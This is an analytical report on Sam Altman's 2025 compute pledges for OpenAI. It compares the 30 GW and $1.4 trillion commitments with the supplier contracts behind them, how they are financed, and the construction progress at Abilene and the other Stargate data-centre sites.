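# Sam Altman's 2025 compute pledges and what has been built

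## What did Altman pledge in 2025, and what do the numbers measure?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. In the autumn of 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity for its AI systems, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. He also said that the company hoped eventually to add another gigawatt every week, but he said explicitly that this was not a commitment.

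OpenAI had already announced Stargate in January 2025 with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company. Stargate's target was $500 billion of data centres in the United States with 10 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI's case for going further, set out in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, is that more computing capacity makes for stronger models and faster service to more users.

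### Why AI companies count in gigawatts

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips, most of them GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. The industry uses gigawatts as shorthand for how much electricity a site can draw and so how much AI computing it can do, as Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) explains. It uses power rather than the number of chips because chips change every year or so, while the power supply limits how many of any kind a site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. A data centre of 10 to 50 MW used to count as large, according to Gardizy's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* (2025), a newsletter from the technology news site The Information.

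A gigawatt of data centre capacity can refer to facility power, which is everything the site draws, including cooling and lighting, or to IT power, which is the part that reaches the computers. Any scoring of the pledge depends on which measure is used. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, IT power is about 0.8 GW out of 1.2 GW. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that facility power at peak is typically about 1.4 times IT power. By its ratios, a site that draws 1 GW delivers about 0.71 GW to its computing equipment, including about 0.63 GW to the servers, of which 0.41 GW goes to the GPUs inside them. Those ratios come largely from Nvidia's reference designs, and real sites vary, especially in cooling efficiency.

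Altman did not specify whether the 30 GW was facility power, the total supplied to the sites, or IT power, the part that reaches the computers. Industry usage suggests he meant facility power, in which case about 21 GW would reach the computers. If he meant IT power, the sites would need a supply of about 42 GW. Either way, the figure describes capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that data centres consume 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

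Power is also a loose measure of computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. To add up different chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. In its data-centre records, Epoch AI puts Abilene at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 850,000 per gigawatt of facility power. Data centres that OpenAI builds in 2030 should provide a good deal more computing per gigawatt.

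A dollar figure can refer to capital cost, which covers building and equipping a site, or to total cost of ownership, which adds the cost of running it over the equipment's working life. An early entry for Abilene in Epoch AI's records, from when two buildings were in operation with 288 MW of facility power, lists a capital cost of about $7.8 billion. Of that, $5.4 billion went on computing hardware, the part of the site that ages fastest, and $2.4 billion on land, buildings, labour and electrical and mechanical equipment. Operating costs were about $0.19 billion a year, so five years of operation would add only about 12% to the capital cost.

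### What Altman said, and how firmly

In August 2025, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI would soon spend "trillions of dollars" on building data centres. He added that economists would call it crazy and reckless.

Altman first set out the goal of a gigawatt a week on 23 September 2025, in "Abundant Intelligence", a short post on his personal blog. He wrote that OpenAI wanted a "factory" that could produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". By "factory" he meant a whole supply chain, from chips and power to construction and robotics. He suggested that with 10 GW, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of computing capacity would have to choose between them. He warned that the work would be "extremely difficult" and that "it will take us years to get to this milestone". He gave no date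 or price, but promised to discuss financing later in the year.

On the day of the post, OpenAI announced five new Stargate sites, which brought the programme's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW. It had also just agreed a plan with Nvidia for up to 10 GW. In *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, Roytburg (2025) put the total at 17 GW and $850 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. For comparison, New York City uses about 10 GW in summer.

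Altman's target inside the company was far larger. The journalist Alex Heath reported that month on a note to staff with a target of 250 GW by 2033, and on 29 September Gardizy also reported 250 GW "of compute in total". Altman told staff that OpenAI was competing against better-resourced companies and that the effort would mean "activating the full industrial base of the world". Gardizy called the figure aspirational and found it hard to see how OpenAI could reach it from the roughly 2.4 GW of Nvidia-based capacity it expected to have at the end of 2025. The target is about a third of peak power consumption in the United States. Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Fortune (2025) that existing grids and power plants could not supply such projects as quickly as the AI industry wanted, but he thought Altman might get his data centres running without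 building that many power plants.

The livestream that OpenAI (2025) held on 28 October, the day it completed its corporate restructuring, is the most informative of these statements. Altman, who said he wanted to clear up confusion about the buildout, put the company's commitments at "a little bit over 30 gigawatts of infrastructure buildout" and about $1.4 trillion in "total financial obligation for us over the next many years". He said OpenAI was comfortable with this amount, given the revenue growth it expected and its ability to raise capital. The total included deals already public with suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle.

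Altman was more tentative about the goal of a gigawatt a week. "We're not committing to this yet, but we are having conversations about it," he said. He called it an aspiration, as was its target cost of "like $20 billion a gigawatt over the five-year life cycle of that equipment". He said the need for it depended on OpenAI's research succeeding and on people wanting the resulting services, and that robots would have to help build the data centres. It would also be some time before the company was in a financial position to "pull the trigger". He gave these qualifications in the same few minutes as the goal itself, which counts against treating it as a broken promise.

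He repeated both claims on X the next day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reports that he described the $1.4 trillion there as a "total cost of ownership" and said that the weekly gigawatt would have to come "at a greatly reduced cost relative to today".

On 6 November, Altman gave the sum a time frame. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion" over the next eight years, according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. He was responding to a dispute that began the day before, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, meaning that taxpayers would cover them in a default. Friar withdrew the remark after heavy criticism, according to *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats "backstop" proposal* (Gülen, 2025).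 Altman's post said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. He also argued that having too little computing power was a bigger and likelier risk for OpenAI than having too much. He granted that the company "could be wrong", in which case the market would deal with it, according to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025).

Within ten days, Altman had described the same $1.4 trillion in three ways. He called it a financial obligation, which is money that OpenAI owes or will owe, and a total cost of ownership, which is an estimate of what equipment costs over its life, whoever pays. He also used the phrase "looking at commitments", which is vaguer than either. The eight-year period, which runs to late 2033, is for the spending, and Altman gave no year in these statements by which the 30 GW would be running. A plausible reading is that the payments cover equipment that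 is installed over several years and then works for about five, but he did not say so.

### What the pledges imply

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is in line with other estimates from the time, though they measure slightly different things. Seetharaman (2025), in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, a Reuters report on the livestream, put the capital cost at more than $40 billion per gigawatt, and Gardizy put the cost of building a 1 GW facility at around $50 billion. Epoch AI's early figures for Abilene are lower, at about $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Counting only IT power raises that figure by about 40%, to $38 billion per gigawatt.

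A gigawatt a week is 52 GW a year. At the $20 billion per gigawatt Altman hopes for, that would cost about $1 trillion a year, the figure in the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). At the $47 billion per gigawatt that the existing commitments imply, it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year.

| | At $20 billion per GW | At $47 billion per GW |
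|---|---|---|
| 30 GW (the commitment) | $0.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 52 GW (one year at a gigawatt a week) | $1.0 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 250 GW (the staff note) | $5 trillion | $11.7 trillion |

The weekly goal therefore depends on cutting the price by more than half. Seetharaman noted that Altman did not explain how costs would fall that far. She took him to mean capital cost, but his mention of a five-year life cycle fits total cost of ownership better. On that reading, the cut is 57%, from $47 billion to $20 billion.

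The Abilene site needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle, covers more land than 450 soccer fields and costs $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At a gigawatt a week, OpenAI would finish a site of that size every eight or nine days. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the AI chips in the world drew a little over 10 GW in January 2026 and had the computing power of about 15 million H100s. The 30 GW commitment is about three times that power draw, and a year of building a gigawatt a week would add about five times as much.

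The weekly goal is roughly consistent with the 250 GW in the staff note, though Altman may not have derived one from the other. If equipment lasts five years, adding a gigawatt a week supports about 260 GW in service, after which each new gigawatt only replaces an old one. The dates fit less easily. If OpenAI had its 30 GW in place and needed 220 GW more, adding it at 52 GW a year would take a little over four years. To finish by the end of 2033, the "factory" would have to reach full speed by about the autumn of 2029.

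### Four stages of a gigawatt

Companies measure both planned and working capacity in gigawatts, which causes most of the confusion about OpenAI's capacity. A gigawatt is "announced" when a company has said publicly that it intends to build it. It is "secured" when OpenAI says a contract provides for it, even if no one has broken ground. It is "under construction" when there is work on the site, and "operational" when the chips are installed and in use.

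Years can separate the first stage from the last. The Information has reported that power for the most ambitious AI data centres is arriving much more slowly than the announcements did. Even the last step takes time. In a March 2026 record for Abilene, Epoch AI's analysts noted that the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but they counted only two buildings as operational. One sign that the newer buildings were not yet operating was that fewer cars were parked beside them.

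Altman's 30 GW belongs at the secured stage because he was adding up commitments. He did not claim that the capacity existed or that construction had started on all of it. The 250 GW was an internal target that became public through reporters, so it had not reached even the announced stage. The weekly gigawatt is an announced goal with no contracts behind it. It is also a rate, while the other two figures are totals. Signed contracts will not count towards it, and OpenAI will have met it only when a gigawatt of new capacity starts running each week.

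## Which contracts stood behind the pledge, and who is paying?

Altman's total of 30 GW and $1.4 trillion was made up of signed cloud contracts, chip orders and a letter of intent. The venture capitalist Tunguz added up the main public deals and reached $1.15 trillion, which he expected OpenAI to spend between 2025 and 2035. The table lists those deals, with a dash where he gives a price but no gigawatts.

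| Supplier | Capacity | Value | How binding | First delivery due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | $300 billion | Five-year contract | 2027 | Oracle says its funding is complete |
| Microsoft | – | $250 billion | Purchase commitment | Not stated | Part of Microsoft's order backlog |
| Amazon | – | $38 billion | Seven-year contract | November 2025 | Full capacity due by the end of the year |
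| CoreWeave | – | $22 billion | Three successive contracts | 2025 | On OpenAI's August list of suppliers |
| Nvidia | 10 GW | Up to $100 billion, from Nvidia to OpenAI | Letter of intent | Second half of 2026 | A $30 billion share purchase and a guarantee instead |
| AMD | 6 GW | $90 billion | Purchase agreement | Second half of 2026 | First named cloud provider starts in 2027 |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | $350 billion (estimate) | Announced collaboration, no public price | Second half of 2026 | First test results for OpenAI's own chip |

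Only the first four rows, all cloud contracts, have a price that OpenAI agreed to pay. They total about $610 billion, or 44% of Altman's $1.4 trillion. The Broadcom figure is Tunguz's estimate, at $35 billion per gigawatt, and the AMD figure is potential revenue. The $100 billion in the Nvidia row is money Nvidia meant to invest in OpenAI, so it does not belong in a total of OpenAI's spending, although Tunguz includes it.

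The AMD deal also returns value to OpenAI. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. If OpenAI earns all the warrants, they work as a large rebate on the chips.

All three chip deals set their first deliveries for the second half of 2026. For the AMD deal, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave will supply 457 MW over six years. TensorWave is the first such provider the partners have named, and its first capacity should start only in the first half of 2027. For Nvidia, Oracle said in late November 2026 that it was on track to hand over racks of the new Vera Rubin chips at its next large Texas campus in "the coming weeks". OpenAI has also developed a custom chip, Jalapeño, for running finished models. Friar (2026) reported in *The full stack behind abundant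 intelligence* that Jalapeño delivered more peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. She also argued that a wide choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices down.

### How one gigawatt can count twice

OpenAI often arranges a data centre's powered building and its chips separately. A lease on a 1 GW building and an order for 1 GW of chips cover the same gigawatt if the chips go into that building. For example, the TensorWave contract's 457 MW falls under the AMD partnership, so adding it to AMD's 6 GW counts it twice.

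The chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom total 26 GW. Adding the nearly 7 GW of Stargate sites planned when Altman spoke gives nearly 33 GW, close to his "little bit over 30". But some or all of the chips for the Stargate sites could come from those deals, so the sum may count the same capacity twice. Altman named suppliers without saying how much each contributed, so his total may or may not include this double counting.

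Dollar figures can overlap in the same way. Amazon's $38 billion contract gives OpenAI the use of Nvidia chips that Amazon has bought, so adding Amazon's fee to the price it paid Nvidia would count the chips twice.

### How firm was the 30 GW?

In April 2026, six months after Altman's livestream, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had identified over 8 GW of capacity and was "planning 30GW by 2030". A person familiar with the matter told Kim that OpenAI had another 14 GW in sight. That would bring the total to about 22 GW, leaving about 8 GW of the 30 GW target without an identified source. Quartz adds that OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year.

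"Identified" and "planning" are much weaker words than "committed". But the memo gave a date for the 30 GW, which Altman had not done in his 2025 statements.

On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had already passed its Stargate target of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, with over 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. This is hard to reconcile with a memo from earlier that month, which put the worldwide figure at just over 8 GW. OpenAI may have signed a large contract in between, or the two figures may use different measures of power.

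The lease OpenAI signed in August 2026 for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows more clearly what "secured" can mean, because many of its terms are public. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops power plants and data centres, will build and own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) described this as an agreement to secure about 8 GW of IT power. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and the development depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028 and will largely use existing grid connections. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction runs to 2032, two years after the target date for the 30 GW.

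The campus's reported size also depends on what is being measured. Nvidia (2026) said in its announcement that SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of new generation to deliver the 8 GW of IT power. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, used the 10 GW figure for the same lease.

If Ohio was not already in the April total, the two announcements come to at least 18 GW in the United States. OpenAI took until August 2026 to arrange that capacity, and much of it is conditional. Altman's word "commitments" therefore overstated what was under contract in October 2025. Nvidia's 10 GW, a third of his total, was based on a letter of intent.

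### Oracle and its lenders pay first

OpenAI's partners pay for most of the construction up front. They borrow money, build or rent the data centres, and repay their lenders out of what OpenAI later pays them.

Oracle's contract is the largest. From 2027, OpenAI is due to pay it an average of $60 billion a year for five years. To have the capacity ready, Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 from shares and debt, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Oracle also rents buildings from developers, who borrow too. TechRepublic's *Oracle's AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* describes a $38 billion loan package, led by JPMorgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ, for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. The developer Vantage owns these campuses and expects to lease them to Oracle, which will run OpenAI's work there. OpenAI's payments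 therefore have to support both Oracle's debts and the developer's.

Oracle has committed to leases that run much longer than its five-year contract with OpenAI. By the end of November 2025, it had $248 billion of lease commitments for data centres and cloud capacity, most of them for 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. Not all of that is for OpenAI, but where it is, Oracle owes rent for a decade or more after OpenAI's contract ends, and would have to renew the contract or find another customer.

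In November 2026 Oracle raised another $10 billion from shares and $10 billion from debt at interest rates of 7% to 8.5%, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle then said that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, including credit from suppliers, and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong. Customers across its large AI contracts have also reduced its bill by prepaying for or supplying $75 billion of hardware. Oracle's lenders are still exposed to the risk that OpenAI cannot afford to pay, which Oracle's statement does not address.

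Microsoft depends on OpenAI too, though its other businesses are far larger. In early 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion commercial order backlog. Fortune (2026) put that share at nearly $250 billion, but 45% of $625 billion is about $281 billion.

### Nvidia's money: from investor to guarantor

The September 2025 letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI covered at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps as each gigawatt came into use, and the companies expected to settle the details within weeks, according to OpenAI (2025). That works out at up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's later estimates for Ohio imply chip sales of roughly $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, so its revenue would have been several times its investment. Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier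 funds a customer who then buys the supplier's products.

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was set out in a letter but never became a contract. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would decide on each investment in stages. That month Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares, less than a third of the planned sum.

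In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion, and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantee covers land, power and "shell" (the building without its computers) for the first 4.25 GW of IT power. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly filing that it may extend its support to about 3.8 GW more but is not obliged to.

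The guarantee helps SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, borrow against OpenAI's rent, but it gives OpenAI no cash. SB Energy has to borrow heavily before it collects any rent. Its lenders expect that rent to repay them, so they need to believe that OpenAI will keep paying for 20 years. OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade credit rating, so without the guarantee, lenders would probably charge SB Energy more or lend it less. With the guarantee, they can look to Nvidia for part of the money if OpenAI stops paying. Nvidia made a profit of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

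Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* makes the same case from the supplier's side, arguing that AI laboratories are growing faster than they can build credit histories and that a good site can house several generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia expects OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to total about 12 GW of its systems through 2030.

If OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its payments, Nvidia's options include taking over the lease, asking SB Energy to find a new tenant and starting a sale of the site. Nvidia then pays the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and the value of the new lease or sale, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. For example, if the guaranteed value of one phase were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion and could then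 claim it back from OpenAI.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that this last right is worth little, because OpenAI would owe the money only after it had failed to pay its rent. The article also questions how easily Nvidia could find another tenant. If OpenAI collapsed, demand for AI data centres would probably be weak, and no campus of this size has ever changed tenants. Nvidia answers that cloud companies, other laboratories and start-ups all use its chips, so someone would buy the capacity. Both arguments are plausible, but the article's is stronger if OpenAI can't pay its rent, which is the only situation where the guarantee would matter.

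Nvidia would bear only some of the losses. Its guarantee on each of the nine phases takes effect when the lease on that phase begins, which Nvidia expects to happen from 2028. Until then, SB Energy, its lenders and its shareholders, who include SoftBank and OpenAI, bear the construction risk. Afterwards, they bear any losses that the guarantee does not cover. Nvidia's exposure shrinks over each 20-year lease, and its obligation ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

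Nvidia says the financing isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is a fair point about the rent, but Nvidia is still using its own credit to create a place for its own chips. The charge of circular financing fits the $30 billion share purchase better, since that put Nvidia's cash into one of its largest customers.

### Has OpenAI cut its spending plans?

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a higher forecast. A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

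The later forecasts are all far below Altman's $1.4 trillion, but his figure covered eight years. Assuming each later forecast covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the yearly averages are much closer than the totals.

| Figure | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 5 years | $120 billion |
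| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | 5 years | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | $856 billion | 5 years | $171 billion |

Even the February figure, which is about a third lower per year, may not have been a cut. OpenAI's payments will rise as more sites open, so the first five years of an eight-year plan should cost less per year than the average. In Tunguz's rough model of the 2025 deals, $644 billion of the $1.15 trillion falls between 2026 and 2030, and nearly half of that in 2030 alone. OpenAI could have planned to spend $600 billion by 2030 on a similar schedule and the rest later. The $856 billion figure suggests a faster pace.

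The comparison is rough because the figures may cover different things. Stan notes that the February figure was for compute and the July one was for computing power and infrastructure. Altman had also called the $1.4 trillion a total cost of ownership, which could include costs that partners pay.

OpenAI's income is small beside any of these figures. The July presentation projected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, or growth of about 77% a year. Over the whole period, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. By April 2026, investors had put in $122 billion in a funding round, less than half of that shortfall.

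The projected cash burn had fallen from about $305 billion in May, while the compute forecast rose. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. That makes the burn a poor measure of the money at risk, because it leaves out what Oracle, SB Energy and the other builders have borrowed in the expectation that OpenAI will pay.

### The dispute over risk

The argument over who would bear the losses became public in November 2025, when Friar made a remark about a government backstop. Altman rejected government guarantees. The Ohio deal has since given one site a private backstop from Nvidia, whose shareholders, rather than taxpayers, would bear the losses it covers.

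Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a broader criticism that December, saying some companies were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless chances) and had turned "the risk dial too far". In February 2026 he added that some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He named no company, but Kim thought OpenAI was the obvious target.

OpenAI answered in its April memo that "compute is now a product constraint", meaning that too little capacity would limit what a company could offer its customers. It estimated that Anthropic would have only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. It wrote that Anthropic's caution looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

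Demand for AI gave OpenAI's position some support. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April, and Kim found that its Claude models were often unavailable because too many people were using them. Anthropic responded to the memo by pointing to a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW from 2027, which its finance chief called its largest compute commitment so far. But a compute shortage in 2026 does not show that OpenAI will be able to pay its bills later in the decade, when they will be many times larger.

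## How much has been built?

At the end of 2025, two months after Altman's livestream, OpenAI was using about 1.9 GW of computing capacity, roughly 6% of the 30 GW he had pledged. The best-documented part of the buildout since then is the Abilene campus, which grew from about 0.2 GW of IT power to an estimated 0.8 GW during 2026. OpenAI's other large American campuses had nothing running when Epoch AI last recorded them.

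### OpenAI's own totals

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Friar described OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning", and it rents nearly all of this capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

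Friar did not say whether her totals were facility power or IT power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they are IT power. If so, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A separate estimate, based on its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives almost the same number. If the 1.9 GW were facility power, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million. Kim reported that the 30 GW target appeared alongside the same 1.9 GW figure in the April 2026 memo to investors, so the target is probably IT power too. That would make it harder to reach than 30 GW of facility power.

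Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) interprets the memo's forecast of a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts as referring to some time in 2027. It reports that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, which is consistent with growth of that order. These are all forecasts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, still gave OpenAI's capacity only up to the end of 2025.

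### Abilene, building by building

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates their openings as follows.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
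| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Building filing and satellite images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate based on an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate based on earlier buildings |

The last figure corresponds to about 1.2 GW of facility power and makes Abilene the third-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of.

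Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the site can use. Analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, work out the power capacity, and check the result against permits and company statements.

Working out when a building opened takes more judgement. In the image from 26 September 2025, Building 1 looked finished and had many cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Crusoe said the first phase was live on 30 September. Oracle had begun delivering racks of chips in June, and the analysts thought three months was long enough to install Building 1's 50,000 chips, so they counted it as operational. They did not count Building 2 until December.

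Satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are running, which led Epoch AI to overestimate Abilene's operating power in April 2026. On 17 April, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four buildings open. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate to 0.3 GW. According to its *Changelog*, it also reviewed the last two buildings and moved their expected opening from July to November.

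The May date for Buildings 3 and 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI allowed a month after Oracle's post, but Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects, cited a Crusoe press release in reporting that the two buildings were still offline in June. Oracle was much firmer in September, when it said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, "have now been delivered to the customer". Epoch AI assumes this means the chips were installed and ready to use.

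Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI based its estimate on Building 3, because Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. It allowed seven months from that stage to opening, but it now dates Building 3's opening to late May, after eight months. An eight-month gap would put Building 8's opening in late November. The campus was therefore probably complete by December 2026, but Oracle has confirmed only three-quarters of it.

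In 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. At the end of that month, Epoch AI counted only half the campus as operational, and Abilene reached 1 GW about four months late. It took about two years and five months from the start of construction, which is still within the range of one to 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI had tracked. OpenAI was using the campus well before it was finished, and announced in April 2026 that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

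### The other Stargate campuses

The table gives Epoch AI's latest figures for the six other American sites in its April survey. Epoch's site records list IT power, while the survey lists facility power.

| Site | Planned IT power | Planned facility power | Latest recorded state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 2.0 GW | Steel frames for three buildings, April 2026 | November 2028 |
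| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2.2 GW | Structural work, no finished roofs, June 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof going up on the first building, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 1.3 GW | Two buildings about half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 1.4 GW | Groundwork for the first building, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
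| Lordstown, Ohio | – | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |

With Abilene, these sites come to more than 9 GW of facility power. If they open as planned, they should hold about 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Newer chips account for much of the sites' planned computing power. Epoch AI expects Shackelford County to get about twice as much computing from each megawatt as Abilene.

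Several of Epoch AI's completion dates are cautious guesses. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from the two to two and a half years that earlier sites took to reach 1 GW after land clearing began. That would mean about January 2028, but it uses a date a year later because delays are more likely than early finishes. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives a date a year later than the one in a stormwater permit, and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* allows an extra year after the local utility is due to supply full power. Only *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes its date directly from a document, the site's environmental analysis.

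Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford County site, had planned to hand over the first building in late 2026. State filings now give February 2027 for the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to install and test the equipment, so the building should be ready in August 2027. Three of the ten buildings, with 420 MW of IT power, should be running by the end of 2027.

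The first building in Milam County could open sooner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the corrected version of the survey, cites filings indicating delivery by October 2026. OpenAI had said Milam County and Lordstown together could reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but that looks unlikely given how little Epoch AI could see at Lordstown.

OpenAI has since added two larger campuses. The first, announced in July 2026, is Project Camellia in Georgia, with 3.2 GW. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts its cost at $30 billion, while *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) puts it at $20 billion. Both figures come to less than $10 billion per gigawatt, so they almost certainly leave out the chips. The second is a leased campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the first 800 MW should arrive in 2028.

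### Why the sites are late and expensive

Many of Stargate's difficulties come from a decision to generate power on site instead of waiting for the grid. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests. The wait for the most efficient kind of gas turbine was also up to seven years.

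Stargate's developers therefore bought whatever equipment they could get sooner. Crusoe got a permit in six days for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene and ordered turbines derived from aircraft engines. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for Shackelford County, and the New Mexico developers chose 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which also need natural gas. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of this kind of private generation across Stargate.

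Crusoe announced that Abilene's first two buildings were operational about 12 months after starting on their structure, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. But the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, The Information reported. Crusoe also missed its March 2026 target for finishing the next two buildings.

On-site power is also expensive. A data centre without its chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, but Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put his company's cost at $19.2 billion, including its gas plants. Epoch AI's early figures for Abilene include only about $8 billion per gigawatt of facility power for everything except computing hardware, so they may leave out much of the power plant's cost.

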